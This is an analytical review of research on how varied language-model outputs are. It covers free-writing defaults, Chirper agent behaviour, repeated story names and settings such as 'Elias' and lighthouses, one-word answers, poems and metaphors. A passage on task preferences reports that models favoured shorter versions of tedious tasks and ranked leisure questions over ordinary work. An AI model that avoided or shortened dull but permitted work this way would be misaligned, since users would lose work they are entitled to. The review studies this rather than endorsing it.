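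Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures. They drew the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, and ran Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die on a grid. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, often had trouble using the tools and stopped early. More capable models tended to cover more distinct topics within a session (a correlation of 0.56 with a general intelligence index).

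The choices differ mainly between models, so someone who used only GPT 5.4 might see a lot of astronomy, even though the 400 sessions together look varied. It is also hard to say how much wider the choices became, because the two experiments share no measure. The essays have labels for tone and theme, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the sessions into kinds of activity, such as web research or mathematical visualisation. Some of the difference may come from having a computer, since a model without a command line can describe a fractal but can't run code to draw one.

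An earlier paper, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), also found strong differences between models. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google as agents with no task. Each had persistent memory and received its own output as feedback, so it could continue indefinitely. In some runs the model produced a series of projects, in some it investigated its own thinking, and in others it developed theories about what kind of thing it is. Some models followed the same pattern in every run. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because there were only 18 runs, an average of three per model.

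An agent that reads its own last message has a subject after the first step, and whatever it happened to begin with may shape everything that follows. Eighteen long runs therefore contain far fewer independent choices of topic than total steps.

### Agents that talk to one another

Language models run every account on Chirper.ai, a social network where agents read one another's posts as well as their own. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents started with a backstory, a personality description averaging 192 tokens. Another 4,805 had none, which makes them a rare large sample of agents without an assigned character.

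Agents without backstories posted mostly about AI and technology, cats, food and music, and often about gaming, sustainability and travel. These are ordinary subjects for social media, and they overlap with the backstories people wrote for other agents, whose top five topics included AI, anime and cats. Across all agents, popular subjects also included Yellowstone Park and conspiracy theories.

Agents without backstories may have picked up the subject of cats from other accounts, many of which had backstories about cats. They could search the web, look up trending posts and reply to those accounts, so their posts don't show that a model with no instructions defaults to cats. A fairer test would use only the posts each agent wrote before reading anyone else's.

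Hashemi and Macy find signs that agents influenced one another. Agents' posts became less similar to their backstories over time. Agents connected by a follow also became more similar to each other, about six times as much after a year, whether or not they had backstories. The researchers call this evidence descriptive because agents also tended to follow accounts that already resembled them. Measuring how similarity changes with the length of the connection helps with that problem, but two accounts might also move towards the same trending topic without either influencing the other.

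Some subjects had little to do with any backstory. Agents discussed whether they lived in a simulation, and 1,833 of them used the hashtag #AIRights, while only 91 used #KillAllHumans. Topic modelling found 89 topics in the posts and 46 in the backstories, but this doesn't show that the agents wrote about a wider range of subjects than their backstories covered, because there were millions of posts and only thousands of backstories.

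Chirper is therefore weak evidence about what a model would write about alone, but better evidence that default topics can shift once a model's output becomes other models' input. Its data are also old for this field, and newer models might behave quite differently there.

### Does free writing predict other choices?

A model that writes about memory when it can write about anything might also choose a question about memory over one about a broken printer. To test this, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B read essays from the free writing and write a casual question that might have prompted each one. For example, it wrote a question about what makes fungi so special for an essay on their hidden complexity.

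The researchers took 20 of these questions, which they call "leisure" questions, and added 180 real questions from Quora in nine categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and product recommendations. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories. For each pair, it named the question it preferred to answer and then answered it.

From these choices the researchers computed Elo scores, the kind of rating that chess players have. If one category's score is d points higher than another's, the model picks it with probability

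P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A category rated 200 points above another is chosen over it 76% of the time, and one rated 600 points above is chosen 97% of the time. Leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points. Explanations of concepts and troubleshooting followed, while product recommendations and ethical judgments scored low for all 20 models. The models ranked the ten categories similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

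This is the best evidence that free writing reflects something more general than a habitual response to one prompt. However, a language model wrote all the leisure questions, while people wrote all the others. The instructions asked for messy, human-sounding questions, but a model might still recognise something familiar in the phrasing. The 20 models also preferred well-written questions in general. Comparing the leisure questions with model-written questions about printers and relationships would separate the effect of subject from that of authorship.

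The models' preferences were less similar for work tasks. Wang and colleagues offered them pairs of realistic professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest, but the median correlation between models was only 0.53. The similarity of models' preferences seems to depend on the options they are given, much as it did when the options changed from essays to tools.

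### Is a stable default a preference?

The two teams use "preference" differently. By "topical preferences", Kwon and Zou mean that a model is more likely to write about some subjects than others. Wang and colleagues borrow the idea of revealed preference from economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they choose rather than what they say. They require the model to do the task it picks, so that the choice has a consequence.

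A tendency alone seems too little to count as a preference. A loaded die lands on six more often than on other numbers, but nobody says that it prefers six. Free writing has the same problem, because an essay about memory doesn't show that the model considered and rejected one about tax law. The paired questions are better evidence because the prompt includes the alternative.

Consistent choices are another reason to use the word "preference". A chooser who takes A over B, B over C and then C over A is hard to describe as preferring any of them. In the Quora experiment, such cycles were rarer among more capable models (a correlation of −0.67), but some of the weaker models mostly chose by position. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues removed this effect statistically when they computed the scores, but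 it is odd to say a model has a strong view about real estate when the order of the options affects its choices much more than the subject does.

The harder dispute is over where these dispositions come from. Wang and colleagues call many of them emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Their main examples are the leisure questions and an aversion to tedium. When models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, they picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. Developers want assistants that will do dull work, so they presumably didn't train in this aversion on purpose.

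That doesn't rule out training as the cause. Much of the text that models learn from includes complaints about tedious work, and a model could pick up the pattern without anyone rewarding it. It could pick up reflective essays the same way. To find out, researchers would have to run the experiment on base models as well, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge they had no access to. So it is reasonable to call the behavior "emergent" if that means developers didn't intend it, but premature to treat the word as an explanation.

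The missing human baseline is a different problem, because it leaves unclear whether these preferences are peculiar to AI. People might also rather explain fungi than recommend a vacuum cleaner, and they would surely rather write metaphors than convert 80 temperatures to Celsius. If they made the same choices as the models, the preferences would still exist, but they would not be specific to models. The Quora experiment would be simple to repeat with people, who could read the same pairs, choose a question and answer it. Kwon and Zou's experiment has no such obvious counterpart, because few people would know how to respond to a prompt that says only "Actually,".

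"Default" is the safer word for what a model writes when it has free choice. Using it doesn't require a view on whether models want anything, and it allows for the choice to change with the wording of the prompt, the available tools or the conversation partner. "Preference" is a better word for choices between pairs of options, in the limited sense that Wang and colleagues give it.

Neither study included a model released since mid-2026, and the defaults may have changed since then. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, expressed a preference for more creative and narrative tasks than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. However, a model's stated preferences may not match what it writes. In interviews about its circumstances for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 often remarked that its answers might be positive only because of its training.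 The same doubt applies to a model's statements about its favourite subjects. Testing whether these newer models still write quiet essays about memory would require giving them the same free choice and counting the subjects they write about.

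## What happens when the user names only a form, such as a story?

Neither "write a story" nor "write about anything you want" specifies a subject, but the stories repeat one another more obviously than Wang and colleagues' free essays do. A story usually needs a character and a place, and the models in Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse study reused a very small set of each.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

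Hamilton and Mimno tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose small models so that a large sample would cost only $180. They sent each model five wordings of the request, including "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", and repeated each wording 1,000 times. They say that larger models in the same families behave similarly and that more complex prompts give similar results, but they publish no figures for either claim.

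To find the words the models used most, the researchers had GPT-5.4-nano extract the first names, settings and occupations from each story. They split phrases into single words, so "old lighthouse" would yield "lighthouse". For each story, they kept only the word in each category that was most common across the whole collection. They then dropped incoherent words and words that only one of the four models had used, which left 71 names, 247 places and 345 occupations. Finally, they used changepoint analysis, which finds where a curve changes course, to separate the most common words in each category from the rest.

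This left three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one place (lighthouse) and seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor). At least one of these eleven words appears in 88.3% of the stories. Adding the next 50 words raises the figure to 98%.

The number eleven depends on the method, because each category had its own cut-off. The list therefore leaves out "village", which appears in 21% of the stories, but includes an occupation that appears in only 1.9%. The shares of individual words are more informative, especially when compared with the shares in the 272,600 human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories based on ideas others post.

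| Word | Share of model stories | Share of Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 0.09% |
| keeper | 48.1% | 0.28% |
| Elias | 26.5% | 0.02% |
| Mara | 16.7% | 0.04% |
| Elara | 13.1% | 0.001% |

At most 1.4% of the Reddit stories contain any of the eleven words. Some of this contrast comes from how the words were selected, since words chosen for being common in one collection will usually be rarer in another. The stories are similar in length, averaging about 640 words from the models and 675 from Reddit, so length doesn't explain the contrast. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the Reddit authors answered many different prompts, while the models answered what amounts to one. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* gave models and people the same prompts, and the models' stories were still more alike than the people's. But Hamilton and Mimno have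 no stories from people who received only the bare request.

Name frequencies are mostly reported as occurrences per million words, which can mislead because a story repeats its hero's name. By that measure, Mara is about twice as common as Elias, although Elias appears in more stories.

Press coverage has misread another of their figures. The name Elias is in only 26.5% of the stories, but Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* reports that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two-thirds of them. The error comes from the 66.6% of stories that contain "some combination" of Elias, lighthouse and keeper. "Some combination" must mean at least one of these words, because the shares for the individual words add up to 125.8%, so at most 62.9% of the stories could contain two or more.

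The models differ widely in the names they use, although Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between the models, which may be true of the list as a whole. Elias is about twelve times as frequent in Gemini's text as in GPT's or OLMo's, and over a thousand times as frequent as in Claude's. Of the three names, GPT uses Mara most and OLMo uses Elara most, while Claude hardly uses any of them. Use of the word "lighthouse" varies less. Claude uses it most, seven times as often as GPT, which uses it least.

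Pooling results across models understates how repetitive a single model can be. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so two people who each asked it for a story would get the same title at least 31% of the time.

The experiment was in English only, but some of the same names are also common in stories in other languages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each built around five pictured or listed elements. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named 75 characters Elias in about 200 stories, even though the request already supplied some of the content.

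Leaving out the five elements made the stories more alike. In a test with 15 chat models, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%. Some habits persist even when the prompt assigns a subject. The word "light" appears in 84% of the stories Hamilton and Mimno studied, and Matthews and Hamilton found it in more than 40% of every model's poems on assigned subjects.

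### Looking for the lighthouse in the training data

Models don't seem to write about lighthouses simply because people often do. Hamilton and Mimno first checked 2,700 contemporary novels. At the rates they found, the word "lighthouse" occurs about once in every two novels, and the name "Elias" about once in every three or four. The Reddit stories they checked next were no closer to the models' output.

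They next searched the training data for OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute publishes. The first stage of training used about 3.9 billion documents, mostly written by people and largely taken from the web. "Elara" occurred less than once per million words in the documents marked as literature. Non-fiction in the web data could have masked how common the eleven words were in stories, so the researchers trained a classifier to pick out fiction. Some of the words were about twice as common there, but still far too rare to explain how often models use them.

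The name Elias Thorne may be more common in later collections of web text. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that it has spread to YouTube, fake news sites and self-published books. Daniel May, a software engineer, found that people hardly searched for the name before late 2025. May also got similar stories from Grok and DeepSeek, which were not in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment. A model trained on newer web text could learn about Elias before post-training begins.

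The last place to look was OLMo 3's post-training data, where the classifier found 78,958 stories. Of these, 3,053 contained at least one of the eleven words, or about 3.9%. (Hamilton and Mimno give 3.8%, which fits the slightly lower total in their breakdown by stage.)

| Post-training stage | Stories | Share with one of the eleven words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
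| Training on preferences between answers | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards | 3,408 | 10.9% |

These percentages are approximate because the classifier makes mistakes. In a test on equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction passages, a quarter of those it labelled fiction were non-fiction.

The stages draw on different sources, so the rising percentages alone don't show that the later stages are responsible. Only 2.6% of stories derived from user chats contain one of the words, compared with 20.4% of those in IF_multi_constraints, a set of instruction-following exercises. Although the supervised data have a lower rate, they contain more than twice as many stories with these words as the other two stages combined. A count of the data can't show whether a large number of examples early on or a higher concentration later affects the model more.

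Many of the stories in the preference data came from another model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in many of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. OLMo may therefore have picked up some of its habits from Qwen. Elara, the name OLMo favours, was also the most common name in text-prompted stories from three newer Qwen models in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. This suggests a link, but nobody has shown that Qwen3 32B was the source, and even that wouldn't explain where Qwen got the name.

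The search also covers only one of the four models, because the data behind Claude, Gemini and GPT aren't public. Hamilton and Mimno think all current models were probably trained on similar preference data. Even if they were, something else must explain why Gemini tends to use the name Elias and GPT tends to use Mara.

### Why so few examples might have such a large effect

Most of the stories in OLMo's post-training data have nothing to do with lighthouses. About three-quarters derive from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from users who received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. When Hamilton and Mimno sorted all the post-training stories into ten topics, the largest topics included fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Several topics featured crude humour and adult content. Stories with lighthouses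 were scattered across the topics, mostly among generic fiction, and didn't dominate any.

Other studies of WildChat describe similar tastes. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations involved fiction, and that users were especially drawn to fan fiction and erotica. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) identified 275,635 story requests in a larger release of WildChat and classified 43.5% as explicit, a category that included sexual content, fetishes and body humour.

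Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, which would leave the most harmless stories as the safe choice. The researchers call this speculation and leave it for future work, although Gizmodo presented it as the answer to a mystery.

The suggestion explains why a model wouldn't write about a famous cartoon character unless asked, but not why it writes about a lighthouse. A bakery or a railway station is just as harmless, and stories set in lighthouses are a minority even among the generic stories in the training data. Something else must make the model more likely to choose a lighthouse than any other safe setting.

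A simpler possibility, also consistent with the overall figure of 3.9%, is that the eleven words were common in the training stories that answered a bare request, one that names no subject. A model learns what kind of story follows what kind of request, so an example in which a user asks for a story about a video game and gets one teaches it little about how to answer a bare request. The stories that answered bare requests are more relevant, and they may be very different from the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2,000 of the 78,958 stories answered a bare request and half of those contained one of the eleven words. Those 1,000 stories would make up only 1.3% of the total.

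Bare requests, such as "write a story", may well be a small part of the data. The story requests that Deshmukh and colleagues studied had a median length of 114 words, enough to supply characters and a plot, but their sample excluded every prompt shorter than 20 words and so couldn't include bare requests like this one. Hamilton and Mimno counted words in the post-training stories without grouping the stories by type of request. Since the OLMo data are public and the researchers have released the identifiers of the 3,053 stories, someone could count the words in answers to bare requests separately, without training a new model. If lighthouses were as rare in those answers as in the stories overall, the case for some other mechanism would be much stronger.

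### Does the same thing happen with one-word answers?

A story involves hundreds of decisions, so it is hard to say exactly how many other stories a model could have written. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) reduced the task to one decision, using 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh gave each request to 105 models from more than 20 developers, eight times per model in separate conversations. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to 2026 releases such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants, then compared the answers as words, so the results don't depend on embeddings or on a model's judgement of similarity.

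In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all answers from all models. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. Agreement was weakest on virtues, where honesty was the most common answer at 23%, and on reptiles, where the most common answer made up 27%.

The closest match to "write a story" is "Pick a word", the only request that doesn't name a category. The models chose "serendipity" 372 times out of 816 (46%). "Apple" came next with 44 answers, and the models gave 122 different words in all.

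These favourites didn't depend on the instruction to use one word, except for people's names. When Parikh dropped the instruction and took the first definite answer each model gave, oak still led with 95%. When asked for a painter, the models mostly gave Picasso under the one-word limit, but their most common answer without it was Vincent van Gogh.

The favourites aren't always the most common words, either. The favourite was the answer most frequent in ordinary text, among those the models gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models named it in only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to ordinary word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12% of answers, instead of the 63% Parikh observed. Lighthouses,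 which are rare in other stories, are likewise common in the models' stories.

To compare models, Parikh scored each answer by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only the other models' answers:

s(a) = −log₂((c + 1) / (N + V))

Here c is the number of times other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers in that category, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other models gave 800 answers, 760 of them "oak", and there were ten different trees in all. Another "oak" would score 0.09 bits, and a tree that none of the other models had named would score 9.7 bits. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely.

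Average scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The most conventional models were mainstream assistants from large developers, while models with light post-training or training for a particular persona were less predictable. Opus 4.5 gave only about 1.2 different answers in eight attempts at the same request. Scores fell over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but some recent Claude models moved away from the common answers. Claude Fable 5, for instance, named gouda as its cheese all eight times, which is a different default but just as narrow for someone who uses only that model.

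The study also followed some answers through training, which Hamilton and Mimno didn't do for stories. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the other models' favourite answer 23% of the time as a base model and 54% after supervised training. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised this only to 57%. Part of the first increase may come from the model learning to answer questions at all. The base model already favoured many of the same answers. When Parikh compared the probabilities it gave to about six popular answers in each category, the overall favourite ranked first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

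The base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised training it was the top choice at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million supervised training examples, so this is another rare word in the data that became a common choice. It fell to 7% and then 2% over the two later stages, whereas stories from the later stages contained the highest share of Hamilton and Mimno's eleven words. Running "write a story" on the same series of OLMo models would show whether the lighthouse also first appears after supervised training.

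### Are people any more varied?

People also have favourites when they are given only the name of a category. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with the first responses that psychologists had recorded from people. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories.

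| Answer | Share of model answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Doctor, as an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| The United States, as a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The country result is easy to explain because the people were American students naming their own country. Models have no home country in that sense, and their answers varied among Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

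The comparison isn't perfectly matched. The students, surveyed around 2004, listed as many examples as they could, and the first item on a list may differ from a single considered answer. Wording also affects the answers. Diamond was 30% of the models' answers for "a gemstone" but 88% for "a precious stone". Parikh reran the six categories whose wording differed, using 44 of the models. Each model also answered eight times and each person only once, but giving every model a single vote doesn't remove the gap. In the 14 categories with full data for people, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

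A person asked to name a tree on eight different days might say "oak" every time, and nobody would find it strange. Variety comes from asking different people. A single chatbot answers millions of people, so its steady preference for oak has a much larger effect than any one person's. Switching to another chatbot usually doesn't help, because it is likely to say "oak" as well.

When models don't give the most common answer, they still tend to give the same alternative. When the condiment wasn't ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh also asked for "an unusual fruit" and got 12 different fruits, up from four for the plain request, but 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

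## How much wider is the range when users name the subject?

When users name their subjects, the answers as a whole cover about as many subjects as the users do. Models still repeat themselves in the details that requests leave open, such as the image in a poem or the turn of a plot, and these details reveal more about what the model contributes.

### Who supplied the variety?

Let T be the topic of an answer and P the prompt behind it. The entropy of the topics in a whole collection is the sum of two parts:

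H(T) = I(T;P) + H(T|P)

H(T|P) is the average entropy among answers to the same prompt, so it measures within-prompt diversity. The mutual information, I(T;P), is how much knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the topic, so it measures between-prompt diversity. Taking the exponential of each term turns their sum into a product, so the total effective number of topics is the between-prompt number times the within-prompt number.

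Suppose "write a story" leads to three topics, in 50%, 30% and 20% of the answers. The entropy is 1.03, which gives an effective 2.8 topics, and all of this is within-prompt diversity because there is only one prompt. Now suppose that ten equally common requests each name a different subject and the model follows them exactly. The effective number of topics more than triples, to 10, but all of the variety comes from the requests. The model has no choice of topic, and all its answers to any one request have the same topic, so the increase doesn't mean that the model has become more varied.

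The same formula works for features that the requests don't specify. In the last three rows of this table, the ten subjects are still equally common, but the feature is the setting of each story.

| Requests and answers | Total effective number | Between prompts | Within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics: one bare request, three topics at 50/30/20 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Topics: ten named subjects, followed exactly | 10 | 10 | 1 |
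| Settings: the same three settings at 50/30/20 for every subject | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Settings: three different settings for each subject, at 50/30/20 | 28 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Settings: one fixed setting for each subject, all different | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The last row shows a limit of the formula. If stories about strikes always take place in a harbour and stories about grief always take place in a garden, all the variety in setting is between prompts, even though the model chose the settings and no user asked for them. Between-prompt diversity therefore includes all variety that depends on the request, not just the variety that users supply.

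A model can also lose some of the variety in the requests. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) defines a transmission score, which is the mutual information between the supplied instructions and the output, divided by the entropy of the instructions. If requests named ten subjects equally often and the model wrote only five kinds of story, one for every two subjects, the score would be ln 5 / ln 10, or 0.70. But their estimation method divides each entropy by the length of its own text, so the estimates aren't literal percentages. A 400-token story that reflected every difference in a 20-token outline would score about 0.05 instead of 1.

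### What would a fair experiment look like?

In a fair experiment, researchers would send the same model two kinds of request, "write a story" and "write a story about" a named subject, with the same settings and length limit. They would repeat each named subject as often as the bare request, because larger samples turn up more rare answers. They would then count something that neither request fixes, such as the story's setting, and compare the effective number within each subject with that for the bare request. They would also need people to answer both kinds of request, since a subject such as deep-sea fishing narrows the possible settings for any writer.

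The subjects should come from real requests, but many of those are near-copies. Deshmukh and colleagues' 275,635 story requests from WildChat fall into only 91,270 groups when software combines near-duplicates. When the researchers could identify an earlier version of a request, it came from a different conversation 94.2% of the time, which suggests that people often open a new chat to try a variation. Treating every request as a new subject would therefore overstate how many subjects users bring. Users also edited the plot in their prompts about ten times as often as the setting, which is a reason to count settings, although the data don't show how many prompts named a setting to begin with.

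No published study appears to have run this experiment in full, though several have run parts of it. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compares the prompt "Write the first chapter of a literary novel" with longer prompts that describe a particular author, the genre and a way of planning the chapter. The longer prompts reduced the mean cosine similarity between chapters by more than 0.1, consistently across all three genres. With the basic prompt, newer and more capable models did not do notably better than older ones. But the author descriptions varied while the basic prompt stayed the same, so the reduction combines differences between prompts with variation among chapters written from the same prompt. Collecting many chapters for each author description would separate the two.

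*Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) compares 2,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers with versions that ChatGPT rewrote from varying amounts of information about each one. The less information ChatGPT had, the more alike its abstracts were. Their variety approached that of the originals only when it had the full abstract. This is good evidence that a partial brief leaves gaps that a model fills in similar ways. The near-match with the full abstract is less impressive, because a model given that much has little left to choose.

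People can also add variety after the model has written a draft. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the AI's first drafts of short stories were on average 43% more similar to one another, by embedding measures, than the versions participants submitted. The participants seem to have varied the wording more than the narrative.

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared models' outputs with their training data in three model families whose training data is public (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They estimated only within-prompt diversity, which is how much the text varies beyond what the input explains. The outputs consistently varied less than the training data, regardless of model size, text length or sampling method. The measure covers variation in the text generally, so it doesn't show how much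 of the gap concerns topics.

### Poems on 248 subjects

Matthews and Hamilton's 1.1 million poems show what a model repeats when the subject changes. They combined 248 subjects with 15 poetic forms to make 3,720 pairs, such as a haiku about incarceration. Nineteen models each wrote one prompt for every pair, and 16 of them then wrote a poem for every prompt. Each of those 16 therefore wrote about 19 poems per pair, all from differently worded prompts.

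Most of these subjects probably had little to do with light, yet the word "light" appears in over 40% of every model's poems. Other frequent words differed from model to model.

| Model | Word | Share of its poems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | quiet | 66% |
| Ministral 3 3B | light | 65% |
| Qwen3 family | world | Up to 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | plea | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | heart | Nearly half |

"Plea" appears in at most 2% of the poems by any model outside the Gemma family. A user tired of a particular word could therefore avoid it by switching models, though "light" would probably still appear.

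Repeated words don't show that the poems share a subject, since a poem about prison can mention light. Matthews and Hamilton also don't report how often human poets use "light", though they presumably use it often. We can't tell whether naming a subject makes the word less common. It appears in a larger share of the stories in the lighthouse study, but those are generally longer, which gives any word more chances to appear.

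Ordinary vocabulary doesn't explain repeated openings and titles as easily. Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". The prompts didn't ask for titles, but models often added them, and 11 models together wrote 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

Word overlap also depended on the form, averaging 0.082 for poems in couplets on the same subject, about half the figure for haiku. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.096 to 0.148, so changing the form could affect overlap as much as changing the model.

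Matthews and Hamilton argue that the models are "lazy", meaning that they can use many more words and rhymes than they normally do. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, even when counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. Yet the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of human poems. Some of that gap comes from sample size, since each model wrote about 70,000 poems and the human collection has 1,442. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs.

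Matthews and Hamilton advise users to make unusual requests, and write in their conclusion that output approaches human diversity for especially rare prompts. This is plausible, but the published similarity scores average over all the subjects, so they don't show whether poems on rare subjects were more varied. The researchers released the prompts but kept the poems private to avoid helping models replace poets, so anyone who wanted to check would have to generate the poems again.

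### Stories by models and people from the same prompts

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* provides a human baseline for stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with two stories by people, and had ten models write two stories for each prompt. The human stories had at least 100 upvotes and were 200 to 300 words long. The two for each prompt went online within 15 minutes of each other, so neither author had much time to borrow from the other.

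The researchers had judges read a reference story and two others for the same prompt, then decide which of the two had a narrative more similar to the reference. When the reference came from one model and the choice was between another model's story and a person's, human judges picked the model's story 91.1% of the time. When a person had written the reference, the human judges still picked a model's story over another person's 72.7% of the time, although that figure comes from only 11 sets of stories.

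The researchers used software to compare summaries of each story's themes, actions and outcomes across 53,240 sets. Its results matched the human judges' choices 82% of the time. By this measure, for the four frontier models and three mid-sized ones, a second story by the same model was usually the closer one, in 74% of cases for Kimi K2.5 and mostly 80% to 90% for the others. For people, the second human story was the closer one in 30.8% of cases, below the 50% that random choices would give.

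Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the frontier models converge on a generic "mean" narrative. This could explain why a person's story would resemble a model's more than another person's, since an average can be closer to the members of a group than they are to one another. For example, points spread evenly along a line ten units long are on average 3.3 units from one another but only 2.5 units from the middle.

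The researchers also tried to make the models' stories more varied. They had the models in each group take turns, showed each one all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled people's.

Changing the sampling settings had even less effect. The researchers tested top-p values from 0.85 to 1.0 and temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of post-training. Top-p made no consistent difference, and temperature made a noticeable difference only for the version that had been through supervised training but not the later stages. A second story by that version was the closer one in 99.2% of cases at the lowest temperature and 76.9% at the highest.

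This method may miss some of what the remedies achieved, because the judge records which story is closer but not by how much. If the models' stories moved twice as far apart but people's stories remained further away, the percentages would stay the same. The researchers also used a small model as the judge for these tests, and it agreed with people 77% of the time. The results are strong evidence that the remedies didn't make models as varied as people, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

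### Metaphors about time and eleven other subjects

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied 100 open-ended requests from WildChat users. The examples they print name a subject, often in some detail, such as a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Twenty-five models each answered every request 50 times. In 79% of model-request pairs, the answers had a mean cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

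The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues also examines 2,150 metaphors about time that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the original models. Of these, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving, so the original description of two clusters, rivers and weavers, doesn't fit the older models either. Three clustering methods produced 42, 5 and 4 clusters from these answers, so any particular number of clusters reflects the method as much as the models.

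The correction makes the time example more extreme, because one image dominates instead of two. But time is also an unusually repetitive subject. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 subjects, including hope, food and the Internet, and the metaphors about time varied least on both of their measures of variety within a single model.

Across the twelve subjects, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers that a labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3. This is probably the most direct published estimate of how much range remains after a user names the subject, at least for metaphors. If no two subjects shared an idea, the combined answers for all twelve would have an effective number of about 40 ideas, and the twelvefold increase would come entirely from using twelve prompts.

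Newer models' answers still have high similarity scores, although a score above 0.8 doesn't always mean a repeated idea. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, answers by the same model on the same subject had a mean similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result.

Neither paper compares the models with people. People might also favour comparing time to a river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowdworkers, but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

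They did find that rewording a request could reduce repetition without changing the subject. They tried five alternatives, such as asking for a metaphor that avoids clichés or telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also couldn't classify between 39% and 45% of these answers, up from 20%, so the count may have missed some of the more unusual ideas.

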